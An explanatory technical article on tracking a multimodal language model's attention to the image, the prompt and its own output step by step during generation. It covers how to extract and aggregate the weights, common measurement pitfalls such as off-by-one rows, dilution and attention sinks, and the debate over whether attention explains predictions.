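# Tracking how attention to context changes across generation steps in multimodal models

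## What attention to context means in a multimodal model

A multimodal language model accepts images, and in some cases sound or video, along with text. It writes its answer one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. For each new token, it draws on the image, the user's text and the answer so far through attention, a mechanism that assigns a weight to every earlier token. In an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), a researcher can record the attention weights at every step, add them up for the image or the question, and plot how the totals change as the answer grows. Researchers disagree about how to interpret these totals.

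*Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026) introduces Fruit-Math, a diagnostic task in which a model must name the fruit in a photograph and then solve a written maths problem. In one example, the photograph shows a strawberry, and the problem says that Heather divides 27 cups of raisins into three equal parts and asks how many batches of cookies one part will make if each batch takes three quarters of a cup. LLaVA-OneVision-7B correctly answered strawberry and 12. Because the photograph and the problem are unrelated, it is clear in advance which part of the input the model needs for each half of the answer.

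### From photograph to tokens

*Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (Pathak and Han, 2026) describes the standard design. An image encoder turns the photograph into a set of vectors (lists of numbers), roughly one for each small patch of the picture. A projector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model, or decoder, then receives the image tokens and text tokens in a single sequence. The image tokens usually outnumber the rest. In an example from *The Cost of Language* (2026), a question with four candidate pictures gave the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B 1,314 image tokens, while the strawberry answer took 19 generation steps, including the one that produced the end-of-text marker. The sequence also contains tokens that the user didn't type, such as role names, line breaks and markers for the start and end of a turn.

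The decoder is a stack of layers. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, studied three models with 18, 28 and 32 of them. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, the head compares the query of $i$ with the key of each token $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the results into weights:

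$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The head then outputs the sum of those tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight. The condition $m \le i$ is the causal mask, which lets a token receive information only from itself and the tokens before it.

Generation has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the decoder processes the image, the sum and the instruction in parallel and stores every token's keys and values in a KV cache. In the second, called decoding, it generates one token per step. As *TGV-KV* (2026) explains, each decoding step takes a single token as input, adds its key and value to the cache, and uses the attention heads to compare its query with every key in the cache. In the strawberry answer, the decoder takes "is" as input and outputs "strawberry", then takes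 "strawberry" as input and outputs a full stop.

Because of the causal mask, the image's stored keys and values stay the same throughout the answer. If attention to the image changes between two steps, the cause must be the new token's query (including its position) or the other tokens added to the cache since the first of those steps.

### A fixed budget at every step

The image, the sum and the instruction are in the context before the answer begins and stay fixed, while the response so far gets longer with each step. Gupta and colleagues call such groups of tokens chunks. A chunk's attention share is the fraction of a step's attention that goes to it, summed over its tokens and averaged over the layers and heads the researcher has chosen.

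The denominator in the formula makes each head's weights at a step sum to one. Averages over heads and layers also sum to one, so when one chunk gains attention, the others together lose the same amount. Suppose the image holds 0.40 of the attention when the model writes "strawberry", and the sum has gained 0.30 by the time the model writes "12". The remaining chunks, including the image, must have lost a total of 0.30. A fall in the image's share does not by itself show that the photograph has become less useful, because the share can fall even if every comparison between the query and an image key stays the same.

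In one example, *The Cost of Language* kept the same four pictures and replaced all the text after them. At layer 22, the images' share of attention rose from 3.63% to 11.09%, though it rose in only 16 of the layer's 28 heads. The model gave the same wrong answer both times. The paper offers this single item as an illustration, not an average result, but it shows that attention to images can triple without improving the answer.

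### Where attention goes, what the output depends on, whether the answer is right

The attention weights recorded for the strawberry answer establish that the model attended to the photograph when it wrote "strawberry". They don't establish that the model would have written something else if the photograph had shown a pear, or that the fruit really is a strawberry, though people who look at a plot of the weights are liable to draw those conclusions too.

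A model's output depends on part of the input if it would change when that part changed, so testing dependence means changing the input or the flow of information from it. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) ran a simple version of this test on 500 questions that all the compared models had answered correctly. It manually obscured the region of the picture that each question was about and measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer fell. A large fall means the answer depended on that region.

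Models often attend to tokens that their answers don't depend on. In the strawberry example, about 0.3 of the attention goes to the first token of the prompt, a marker that opens the user's turn and carries no information about fruit or raisins. When Gupta and colleagues blocked attention to that token throughout the response, accuracy did not drop. Some image tokens are similar. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) moved attention away from such "sinks" and the answers stayed the same. This can happen because a head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight, so a large weight on a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the head's output.

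A heavily weighted region can even count against the answer. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the 10% of image regions that a visual question-answering model attended to most, and in numerous cases the model became more confident in its original answer. They tested models older than today's multimodal language models, so it is unclear how often this happens now. In both older and newer models, though, attention weights are never negative, so they cannot distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it.

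A model's answers can also depend on the image patches it attends to without the sharpness of its attention indicating whether they are correct. Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of image patches with the most attention, and accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points on one model and 11.3 on another, so the answers did depend on those patches. Showing that attention had singled out the patches that mattered most would also require knowing how much accuracy falls when the same number of little-attended patches are masked. Across 3,090 items, the sharpness of the attention map over the image had practically no correlation with whether the answer was right (-0.012 for one measure and 0.001 for another). A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of a model did recover some signal, so attention carries some information about correctness, but not in the feature that a person would read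 off a heatmap. The models were small, at 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the study measured how concentrated attention was within the image, not the image's share of total attention.

Attending to the right part of the context does not guarantee a correct answer. In Fruit-Math, attention to the sum peaks just when the model writes its answer, yet that answer is wrong about 96% of the time. This may be partly because Gupta and colleagues capped responses at 25 tokens and asked for the number straight away, which left no room for working. Conversely, a model with no access to the photograph will sometimes correctly say "apple".

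### The debate of 2019

The demand that attention measurements come with a test of dependence goes back to an argument about much simpler models. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word in both directions and then use a single layer of attention to weight the words before making a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explained the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

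Neither expectation held up well. They compared attention with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each word's input. The rank correlation, where 1 would be perfect agreement, averaged 0.37 on IMDb film reviews and around 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. They then shuffled the attention weights at random. Finally, they searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, and they often found them. In one negative review, the model's attention focused on the word "waste", but a substitute set of weights focused on "was" and left the output unchanged. Hospital records of diabetic patients were among the exceptions. A few words in these records indicate the diagnosis, and moving the attention did change the model's prediction.

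Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected mainly that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and then picked new ones separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens and the model's prediction is a single number, so many sets of weights will yield the same prediction, but that doesn't show that any trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false.

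They backed this with experiments. On some datasets, a model forced to weigh all words equally did about as well as one with learned attention. On one set of news articles, for example, their F1 scores were 0.960 and 0.964, where 1 is perfect. The dispute doesn't matter for such datasets, or as they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it." They also imposed the learned weights on a plainer network that sees each word without its neighbours. On IMDb, it scored 0.905 with those weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with adversarial ones, which suggests that learned attention had captured real information about which words matter.

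But their most demanding experiment partly supported the opposite conclusion. They trained a complete model to imitate the original's outputs while keeping its attention far from the original's. This worked on all four datasets they tried, though the distortion was milder than Jain and Wallace had reported. They conceded that this should worry anyone who wants the one faithful account of a prediction from attention. In their view, whether attention explains anything depends on whether one wants a plausible account, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which matches what the model computed.

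The reply weakens the original result but doesn't overturn it, and neither justifies using attention weights alone to infer how much a model's output depends on each input. A follow-up, *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), went further and questioned why anyone would use attention to get faithful importance scores when saliency methods are designed to provide them.

Nobody in that exchange tested a model that writes text token by token, so their numbers do not apply to multimodal models. But *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) raises the same concern about these models, that attention is not necessarily causal contribution. Jain and Wallace suspected that attention was misleading partly because the network had already mixed information between words before weighing them. This explanation fits the newer models especially well, because a decoder with 28 layers mixes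 its tokens repeatedly. LLaVA-OneVision places the image before the text, so by the middle layers the tokens of the raisin sum may hold information about the strawberry, and attention to "the text" can pick it up. Qwen2.5-VL places the image after the text, so its image tokens can take in information from the question.

### Why people track attention over steps

Much of the interest comes from hallucination, especially hallucinated mentions, where the response names an object that is not in the picture. A false object enters the response at a particular step, so an average over the whole response could easily hide what went wrong there. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) questions the common view that models hallucinate when they attend too little to the image. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) objects that work based on this view typically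 assumes the shortage without measuring it, then treats any success from raising image attention as proof. That inference is unsafe because total attention is fixed, so raising the image's share lowers the share left for everything else, and the benefit may have come from that reduction.

A newer reason to track attention is that models now often write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on four benchmarks, attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined steadily, while attention to the model's own text kept rising until it dominated. The fear is that the model ends up reasoning from its own description of the image, including any mistakes in that description. *Look at Where You Think* (2026), which examined responses with a median of about 3,300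 thinking tokens, attributes most of the decline in attention to the image to the growing amount of text, and some of it to a weaker preference for the image in the attention heads it studied.

The remaining reason, and the most commercial, is memory. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, as *Visual Cache Reuse for Efficient Multimodal Inference* (2026) notes, and images make sequences long. If later steps hardly attend to the image, an engineer might delete most of its tokens to save memory, but it is hard to choose which ones. *MM-ShiftKV* (2026) argues that attention during the first pass over the prompt poorly predicts which tokens decoding will need, because the emphasis shifts from perception towards language once the model starts to write. The timing of the deletion also matters. If the user had asked for the sum first and the fruit second, deleting the image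 after the opening steps would have removed it before the one step that needed it.

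## Recording attention token by token in one response

A recording of the strawberry answer has one row for each generation step and one column for each chunk of the context. To make it, a researcher assigns every token in the context to a chunk, runs an open-weight model in a mode that exposes its attention weights, and computes each chunk's share of attention at every step. Gupta and colleagues released a toolkit that does this for the models they studied. Its PyPI documentation, *OTaT*, describes a function that takes an image, a text and an instruction and returns the output tokens and the attention series. Researchers using other models have to write the procedure themselves, and most mistakes in it still produce a plausible plot.

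### Getting the weights out of the model

Researchers usually run open models with Hugging Face's Transformers library. Its *Attention backends* page lists several implementations of the same attention computation. The basic one, called eager attention, builds the full table of weights in memory. FlashAttention is faster because it works through the table in small blocks. *OrigaMI* (2026) explains that FlashAttention ends up with only the product of the weights and the values, so it has no weights to return. Researchers therefore load the model in eager mode. The image encoder can keep a fast implementation, because the attention share concerns only the decoder and the library accepts a separate setting for the encoder.

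The researcher also has to request the weights when generation starts. According to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the library returns one element per generated token, and each element contains the weights of every head in every layer. In *Visualising VLM attention*, Naqvi (2025) used RoboBrain2.0-3B, which has the same architecture as Qwen2.5-VL, as an example. The prompt, a photograph of cats with a request to describe the one on the left, was 410 tokens long. The first element held a 410-by-410 table for each head, because prefill computes attention for every token in the prompt. The second held a single row of 411 weights for each head. Only the last row of each table in the first element belongs in the recording, because the model used that row to generate the first token of the answer.

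Gupta and colleagues warn that eager mode is significantly slower than FlashAttention, but the one direct measurement here suggests a smaller penalty. *VisConf* (2026) replayed stored answers to 120 prompts through Qwen2.5-VL-3B in both modes. Eager mode took 0.99 times as long as FlashAttention-2 with 8 answers per prompt, 1.01 times as long with 16, and 1.18 times as long with 32. The model was small, and longer sequences should widen the gap because the table of attention weights grows with the square of the length. For a single response, memory is more likely to be the problem than time.

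### Mapping every token to a chunk

The researcher should print the actual token sequence, including the markers and role names that the user didn't type, and note where each chunk starts and ends. Gupta and colleagues give these orders for Fruit-Math:

| Model | Order of the context |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | turn-start marker, "user", space, **image**, line break, **sum**, **instruction**, turn-end marker, turn-start marker, "assistant", line break, **answer so far**, current token |
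| Qwen2.5-VL | turn-start marker, "system", line break, system instruction, turn-end marker, line break, turn-start marker, "user", line break, **sum**, **instruction**, image-start marker, **image**, image-end marker, turn-end marker, line break, turn-start marker, "assistant", line break, **answer so far**, current token |

The way the researcher writes the prompt partly determines where the image appears in the sequence. Naqvi listed the photograph before the question, and the sequence kept that order, even though his model shares Qwen2.5-VL's architecture. A study should therefore report the sequence it used as well as the model's name.

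Image tokens are easy to find in these models because they all have the same placeholder ID in the input. Naqvi's photograph had 46 by 34 patches, or 1,564, which the model merged in groups of four to make 391 image tokens. His code located the image by its start and end markers but included the start marker in the slice, giving 392 positions. The extra token may not matter much, but it is safer to exclude special markers because they sometimes receive a great deal of attention.

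Control tokens need their own chunks for the same reason. Ruiz (2025), in *Drilling Down into Multimodal Attention*, studied Google's PaliGemma2, which places a beginning-of-sentence marker between the image and the user's text. He divided the context into the image, that marker and the remaining text. The text tokens attended to the marker at least as much as to all 256 image tokens combined, and the marker itself attended mostly to the image. Averages over 1,000 images and questions were similar to his first example. Ruiz suspects that the marker collects visual information and passes it on, though he did not test this by cutting the marker off. Counting the marker as text would have hidden this pattern.

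### The attention share

With the weights and the chunk boundaries in hand, Gupta and colleagues define the attention share of chunk $c_k$ at step $t$ as

$$\alpha_t(c_k) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=s_k}^{e_k-1} A_t[l,h,t,j]$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $H$ the number of heads in each. The chunk starts at position $s_k$ and ends just before position $e_k$. The term $A_t[l,h,t,j]$ is the weight that head $h$ of layer $l$ gives to token $j$ when it updates the current token. (The formula uses $t$ both for the step and for the current token's position in the sequence. In code these are different numbers, since the prompt comes first.)

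This invented example has one layer, two heads and eight tokens divided into four chunks. The current token counts as part of the answer so far, although Gupta and colleagues list it separately.

| Chunk | Head 1 | Head 2 | Attention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First marker (1 token) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Image (3 tokens) | 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.50 | 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Sum (2 tokens) | 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.15 |
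| Answer so far (2 tokens) | 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The image's share, averaged over the two heads, is (0.50 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.30, which matches neither head's own share. With more layers, the researcher repeats the calculation for each layer and averages the results. If the shares at a step don't add up to one, apart from rounding, some token is missing from the map or belongs to two chunks.

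The researcher can sum or average first and get the same result. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) averages the weights over heads and layers before dividing them among the image, the prompt text and the generated text, which gives the same shares as the formula would with those chunks. But the paper then averages over the whole response, which leaves three numbers and discards the changes between steps.

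Other departures do change the numbers. Naqvi deleted the system prompt because it seemed to attract a lot of attention. Naqvi also set the weight on the first marker to zero and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. In the invented case, the same rescaling would raise the image's share from 0.30 to 0.30 / 0.65, or 0.46, although the model hadn't changed. In Naqvi's recording, the image's share was 0.16 at the first word, 0.33 while the model was writing "tiger-striped", and 0.10 at the end-of-text marker. The rise and fall are informative, but those values aren't comparable with unrescaled ones from another study.

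### Generating first and reading later

The researcher can record attention after the model has finished writing, by appending the answer to the prompt and running the decoder once over the whole sequence. This works because the causal mask makes the weights for "is" the same whether or not "strawberry" already follows it. Each head produces one table covering every step of the response. For the strawberry answer, the relevant 19 rows run from the line break at the end of the prompt to the "2" in "12". According to Hugging Face's documentation, the library can switch attention implementations without reloading the model, so the model can write its answer with FlashAttention and then process the full sequence in eager mode.

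The two implementations round differently, so the weights may differ slightly from those in the original run. The problem is more serious if the researcher blocked attention to the image at one step, or the software deleted image tokens from the cache halfway through, because an ordinary reading pass then returns weights that the model never used.

The attention mask used for recording must also match the one used during generation. Ruiz describes how PaliGemma2 lets all prompt tokens attend to each other in both directions and applies a causal mask only to the answer. If the researcher gives such a model the finished answer as part of the prompt, the image tokens can attend to the answer, and the recording is wrong from the first row. Hugging Face warns that if a user registers a custom attention function without a matching mask function, the library passes it no mask, and the causal constraint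 can disappear without an error message. For an ordinary causal decoder, it is enough to check that every weight on a later token is zero.

### What it costs in memory

A full set of tables is large. For a sequence of 3,000 tokens in a decoder with 28 layers and 28 heads per layer, at 2 bytes per weight, it takes

$$3{,}000 \times 3{,}000 \times 28 \times 28 \times 2 \approx 14.1 \text{ billion bytes}$$

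or about 14 GB, on top of the memory for the model itself. One step needs only one row per head, which is 3,000 × 28 × 28 × 2 bytes, or about 4.7 MB. Summing that row over, say, 12 chunks reduces it to about 19 kB, and averaging over layers and heads leaves 12 numbers. The full tables grow with the square of the length, so a response with a long chain of reasoning, at 30,000 tokens in all, would need about 1.4 TB.

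Recording during generation also takes a lot of memory unless the researcher discards weights along the way. Suppose that 2,000 of the 3,000 tokens are the prompt. The tables from prefill take about 6.3 GB and the rows from the later steps another 3.9 GB, all of which accumulates in the library's output. A hook, a small function that runs whenever a layer finishes, can prevent this by summing the rows it needs by chunk and discarding the table. Even in a reading pass over all 3,000 tokens, the weights then occupy about 0.5 GB at a time, because only one layer's tables exist at once. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), which deals with reasoning of more than 2,000 tokens, saves space by keeping only the weights from text to image and storing them at 2 bytes each.

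For very long responses, it is better to keep the fast kernel and get the sums from it directly, using a method described in *When Vision Becomes Text* (2026). A head's output is its weights multiplied by the tokens' values, so replacing the values with labels makes the output a set of summed weights. The paper labels image tokens individually because the sums are used to decide which of them to delete. For attention shares, it would be enough to give each token a 1 in the column for its chunk and a 0 in the others. Head 1 in the invented case would then output 0.30, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.10. This method needs a second attention computation in each layer, but it avoids building the full table.

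Some other shortcuts may not give the image's true share of attention. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, stores each layer's inputs and afterwards recomputes the attention of a single layer from the robot's action tokens to the image. It normalises those weights over the image tokens alone, which is fine for finding where in the picture the model attends but would make the image's share exactly one at every step. The denominator must include every token in the context to give a real share. *OrigaMI* replaces FlashAttention with a kernel that exports weights, but only those above a threshold. If an image of 1,314 tokens holds 0.30 of the attention, spread evenly, each token gets about 0.0002, so a threshold could easily remove the whole image while keeping the first marker.

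### The off-by-one trap

The query at each step comes from the input token, not the output token, so the attention weights that led to "strawberry" are in the row for "is", the token before it. A researcher who looks up the row for "strawberry" gets the weights from the next step, which produced the full stop.

This mistake is hard to notice because the wrong row also looks right. Gupta and colleagues found that attention to the image is high when the model produces "strawberry" and remains high at the next step, when "strawberry" is the input and the model produces a full stop. They suggest that the query from "strawberry" matches the image because the word names what the image shows. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. Whatever the cause, high attention to the image at the full stop doesn't mean that the model needs the image to choose that token. Likewise, attention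 to the sum is high when the model produces the end-of-text marker, because the input at that step is the last digit of the answer.

Labeling each step with both its input token and its output token avoids this mistake. Counting words is unreliable because the fruit's name doesn't always come right after "is". In one of the paper's examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote "is an apple", so the step whose input was "is" produced "an". In another, Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote "peaches" as two tokens, "pe" and "aches". The step that produced "aches" had "pe" as its input, and three consecutive steps had part of the fruit's name as input, output or both.

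### The strawberry answer, step by step

Gupta and colleagues plot LLaVA-OneVision-7B's answer over steps 0 to 18, with the input token below each step and the output token above it. Five lines show the attention shares of the image, the sum, the instruction, the answer so far and the first marker. The lines may not add up to one, because the plot leaves out the remaining control tokens.

At step 0, the model takes the line break that ends the prompt as input and outputs "The". The answer has no earlier tokens yet, so their share of attention is zero. That share tends to grow as the answer gets longer. Steps 1 to 5 produce "fruit in the image is", which the model could copy from the instruction. Attention to the image spikes at step 6, where the input is "is" and the output is "strawberry". It is still high at step 7, where the model takes "strawberry" as input and outputs the full stop.

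Attention to the instruction rises around that full stop, when the model has finished the first task and the instruction contains the second. Steps 8 to 14 produce "The answer to the math puzzle is", again mostly in words from the instruction, and step 15 produces a space. Attention to the sum spikes at steps 16 and 17, when the model produces the number. At step 16 the input is the space and the output is "1", and at step 17 the input is "1" and the output is "2". At step 18 the model takes "2" as input and produces the end-of-text marker.

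The first marker's line stays close to its average of about 0.3, so subtracting that average leaves values near zero. The changes from step to step are more useful than the height of any line, and here they follow the order of the tasks.

In this example, the model followed the requested wording exactly and got the sum right, which it rarely does in Fruit-Math. In the paper's example from the smaller LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, the model shortened the first sentence to "The fruit is pineapple" and gave the sum as "10.00", so the same step number refers to different parts of the response in the two plots.

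### Layers that have no attention weights

The formula requires every layer to compute a softmax weight for every earlier token. Some newer open models use linear attention in certain layers instead. These layers keep a running summary of fixed size, which they update and read at each token, rather than comparing the current token with each stored key. Eager mode therefore has no attention weights to return for these layers.

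In the simplest form of linear attention, a researcher can still calculate how much each earlier token contributed to the output. These contributions are positive and sum to one, so they could be treated as weights, though the researcher would have to save the keys and do the calculation separately. Many versions drop the normalisation or overwrite older information as new tokens arrive. Contributions can then be negative and need not sum to one, so the attention share is undefined in those layers.

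The practical choice is to average over only the softmax layers and state how many there are. In a model with 40 layers, 10 of them softmax, $L$ would be 10. The shares would still sum to one, but they would exclude any information that reached the current token through the other 30 layers, so a low share for the image would be weaker evidence than in LLaVA-OneVision.

Sliding-window layers, in which a token attends only to a limited number of recent tokens, present a milder version of the problem. They have softmax weights, so the formula works. But once the response is long enough to push the image out of the window, the image's share of attention in those layers is zero, whatever the model is writing. Averaging these layers with the others makes it look as if the model is gradually attending less to the image.

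## Choosing a measure and correcting for its biases

The attention share shows how a model divided its attention at one step. A researcher needs other measures to tell whether the model favours the photograph over its own text, whether it attends to the strawberry or the background, or whether the attention affected the word it wrote. The measures can disagree about the same response. Much of the disagreement arises because the context gains tokens at each step and a few tokens attract attention whatever the model is writing.

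### Dilution

Take a single head at a single step. Let $n_c$ be the number of tokens in chunk $c$, and let $m_c$ be the average of $\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})$ over those tokens. The chunk's share of that head's attention is

$$\alpha(c) = \frac{n_c\, m_c}{\sum_{c'} n_{c'}\, m_{c'}}$$

The average $m_c$ measures how well the query matches the chunk's keys per token, while $n_c$ is the chunk's size. Each new response token adds to the denominator, so the image's share falls as the response grows (dilution), even if every $m_c$ stays the same.

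Suppose the context holds 600 image tokens and 100 other prompt tokens, and a head gives every token equal weight:

| Generated tokens | Image share | Prompt share | Generated text's share | Image share / prompt share | Lookback ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600/710 = 0.845 | 0.141 | 0.014 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 600/800 = 0.750 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 700 | 600/1,400 = 0.429 | 0.071 | 0.500 | 6 | 0.5 |

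The image's share of attention drops from 0.85 to 0.43, even though the head weights all tokens equally throughout. A plot of that share would correctly show that the image gets about half as much attention as before, but it would be wrong to conclude that the head now gives each text token more weight than each image token. In this example, dilution does not affect the measures in the last two columns.

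Dilution has little effect in short responses. With these token counts, the 18 tokens of the strawberry answer would lower the image's share of attention by about 0.02. Dilution alone can't raise that share, so it can't explain the spike at "strawberry". It does contribute to the rising share of attention on the answer so far, which Gupta and colleagues interpret as a sign that models actively use their own output. Their blocking experiments are better evidence for this, because the answer's share would also rise for a head that attended equally to every token.

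The image can also receive a low share of attention because its tokens match the query poorly. In *Look on Demand*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) treat this separately from dilution. They examined Qwen3-VL-8B at the first token of its answers to science questions, before any generated text could dilute the image. In all 35 reported layers, text tokens had higher average pre-softmax scores than image tokens, by a factor of about 2.5 overall.

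That factor is less meaningful than it seems, because adding the same constant to every score changes the ratio between two averages but leaves the attention weights unchanged. Average scores of 5 and 2 differ by a factor of 2.5, but after adding 10 to each, they differ by a factor of 1.25. The paper also compares total scores to check that the gap isn't due to the number of image tokens. This check is weaker still, since adding a constant raises the larger chunk's total more and can reverse which total is higher. Exponentiating the scores before averaging them, as $m_c$ does, avoids both problems, because the added constant multiplies every $m_c$ by the same amount and cancels in their ratios.

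### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, wanted to detect when a text-only model departs from a document it has been given. For each head in each layer, they computed

$$\text{LR}_t = \frac{\bar{A}_t(\text{context})}{\bar{A}_t(\text{context}) + \bar{A}_t(\text{new})}$$

where $\bar{A}_t$ is the mean attention weight per token, over either the context or the newly generated text. Both means have the same softmax denominator, so it cancels and leaves $m_{\text{context}}/(m_{\text{context}} + m_{\text{new}})$. The lookback ratio therefore tells whether a head favours a typical context token or a typical generated token. A value of 0.5 means neither. At the first step there is no generated text, and the ratio is undefined.

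In a multimodal model, the context includes the image, the question and the control tokens, so a ratio for the whole context doesn't isolate the image. A researcher can compute the ratio for the image tokens alone, but can then expect low values. If 600 image tokens share 0.30 of the attention and 10 generated tokens share 0.10, the mean attention per token is 0.0005 for the image and 0.01 for the generated text. The ratio is then about 0.05, even though the image receives three times as much attention in total. The level of this ratio is hard to compare between models because the number of image tokens depends on the image's resolution and on how the model merges patches.

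The ratio can also drift as the response gets longer. Consider a head that gives the current token 100 times the weight of any other token, and treats all the others equally. With 10 generated tokens, the current one dominates their mean and the lookback ratio is 0.08. With 100 it is 0.33, and with 700 it is 0.47. The head's behaviour hasn't changed, but the mean over generated text includes more low-weight tokens. This bias runs in the opposite direction to dilution, so an image share that falls while the lookback ratio rises may result only from a longer response. Leaving the most recent tokens out of the second mean reduces the drift, but also ignores real attention to recent text.

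### Comparing the image with the prompt

Dividing the image's share by the prompt's share avoids averaging over generated text altogether. Within one head,

$$\frac{\alpha(\text{image})}{\alpha(\text{prompt})} = \frac{n_{\text{image}}\, m_{\text{image}}}{n_{\text{prompt}}\, m_{\text{prompt}}}$$

The number of image and prompt tokens and their stored keys stay fixed during generation, so for a fixed query, the ratio of image attention to prompt attention doesn't depend on how much text the model has added. In a real response the query changes at every step, so a change in the ratio reflects a shift between the image and the prompt. The ratio can't show whether both are losing attention to the generated text, so the attention share is still needed.

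The cancellation fails if the researcher averages the shares over heads before dividing. In this invented case, head A gives almost no attention to generated text, while head B comes to give it three quarters:

| | Image share, before | Prompt share, before | Image share, after | Prompt share, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Head B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
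| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.425 | 0.20 |

Head A's image-to-prompt ratio stays at 4 and head B's stays at 0.25, but the ratio of the averages rises from 1 to 2.1, as though the model had shifted its attention towards the image. The ratio rises because head B, which favours the prompt, attends to the new text and so contributes less to both averages. If head A had attended to the new text instead, the ratio would have fallen to 0.47.

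It is safer to take the logarithm of the ratio in each head and then average the logarithms. In the example, that average is zero both times. Heads that give almost no attention to either chunk produce erratic logarithms, so it makes sense to exclude them by a rule set beforehand. Lookback ratios also need to be computed for each head before averaging.

A longer response can still change the ratio indirectly, by changing the query. After the first layer, the query contains information that earlier layers gathered, including information from the generated text. A measure should record this effect because it is a change in what the model computes.

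### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are tokens that receive a lot of attention but contribute little. They include the first marker of the strawberry prompt and some image tokens. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B attended to the same irrelevant image tokens whether the text token was "knife" or "cup". Most of these image tokens were in the background.

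Because their positions didn't depend on the word, Kang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the tokens themselves. Each token has a hidden state, a long vector that the layers update in turn. The irrelevant image tokens had enormous values in a few of its dimensions, and these were the same dimensions that stand out in the first token of a text prompt. In models built on LLaMA-2, they are dimensions 1415 and 2533. This suggests that a multimodal model inherits its sinks from the language model inside it. The test for a sink is

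$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in D_{\text{sink}}} \frac{|x[d]|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d'=1}^{D} x[d']^2}} \ge 20$$

where $D_{\text{sink}}$ is the set of sink dimensions and $D$ is the length of the hidden state. A token passes if one of those dimensions is at least 20 times the root mean square of the whole vector.

Performance hardly changed when Kang and colleagues stopped text tokens from attending to the visual sinks, but it dropped substantially when they blocked attention to the same number of randomly chosen image tokens. They also measured how much each token added to a head's output, using the length of the vector $A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$, where $W_{OV}$ is the matrix that turns a hidden state into the head's output. Visual sinks contributed much less than other image tokens despite their large attention weights. This value-weighted measure is more informative than the weight alone, but computing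 it requires the hidden states and the model's matrices. A long vector may also point in a direction that doesn't affect the next word.

Visual sinks inflate the image's attention share. Suppose a head gives the image 0.40 of its attention, of which 0.30 goes to two sinks in a blank wall. Only 0.10 is left for the rest of the picture, but the 0.40 share makes the head look strongly visual. Kang and colleagues therefore compute the visual non-sink ratio, which is the attention to ordinary image tokens divided by the attention to all image tokens. In this example, the ratio is 0.25. They found that heads with a high ratio tended to focus on the part of the picture that the text mentioned, while those with a low ratio had scattered attention patterns.

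The simplest correction when tracking attention over steps is to give visual sinks their own chunk, as with control tokens, so that the total remains one without rescaling. The lookback ratio needs the same separation. For example, if the first marker holds 0.30 of the attention and 709 other tokens, 10 of them generated, share the rest equally, counting the marker as context raises the ratio from 0.50 to 0.59.

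### Subtracting the baseline

Gupta and colleagues deal with sinks by subtracting each chunk's average:

$$\tilde{\alpha}_t(c) = \alpha_t(c) - \text{mean of } \alpha(c) \text{ over all steps and samples}$$

This flattens the first marker's line and makes the spikes in the other lines easier to compare. If the chunks cover the whole context, the values after subtraction add up to zero at each step, so a bar above zero for one chunk means a bar below zero for at least one other.

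Subtracting each chunk's average attention can show when a chunk gets more attention than usual, but not which chunk gets more attention at a given step. Suppose the image averages 0.30 and the raisin sum averages 0.08. If the image gets 0.36 at some step and the sum gets 0.18, their baseline-subtracted values are +0.06 and +0.10. The sum has the higher value even though the image gets twice as much attention.

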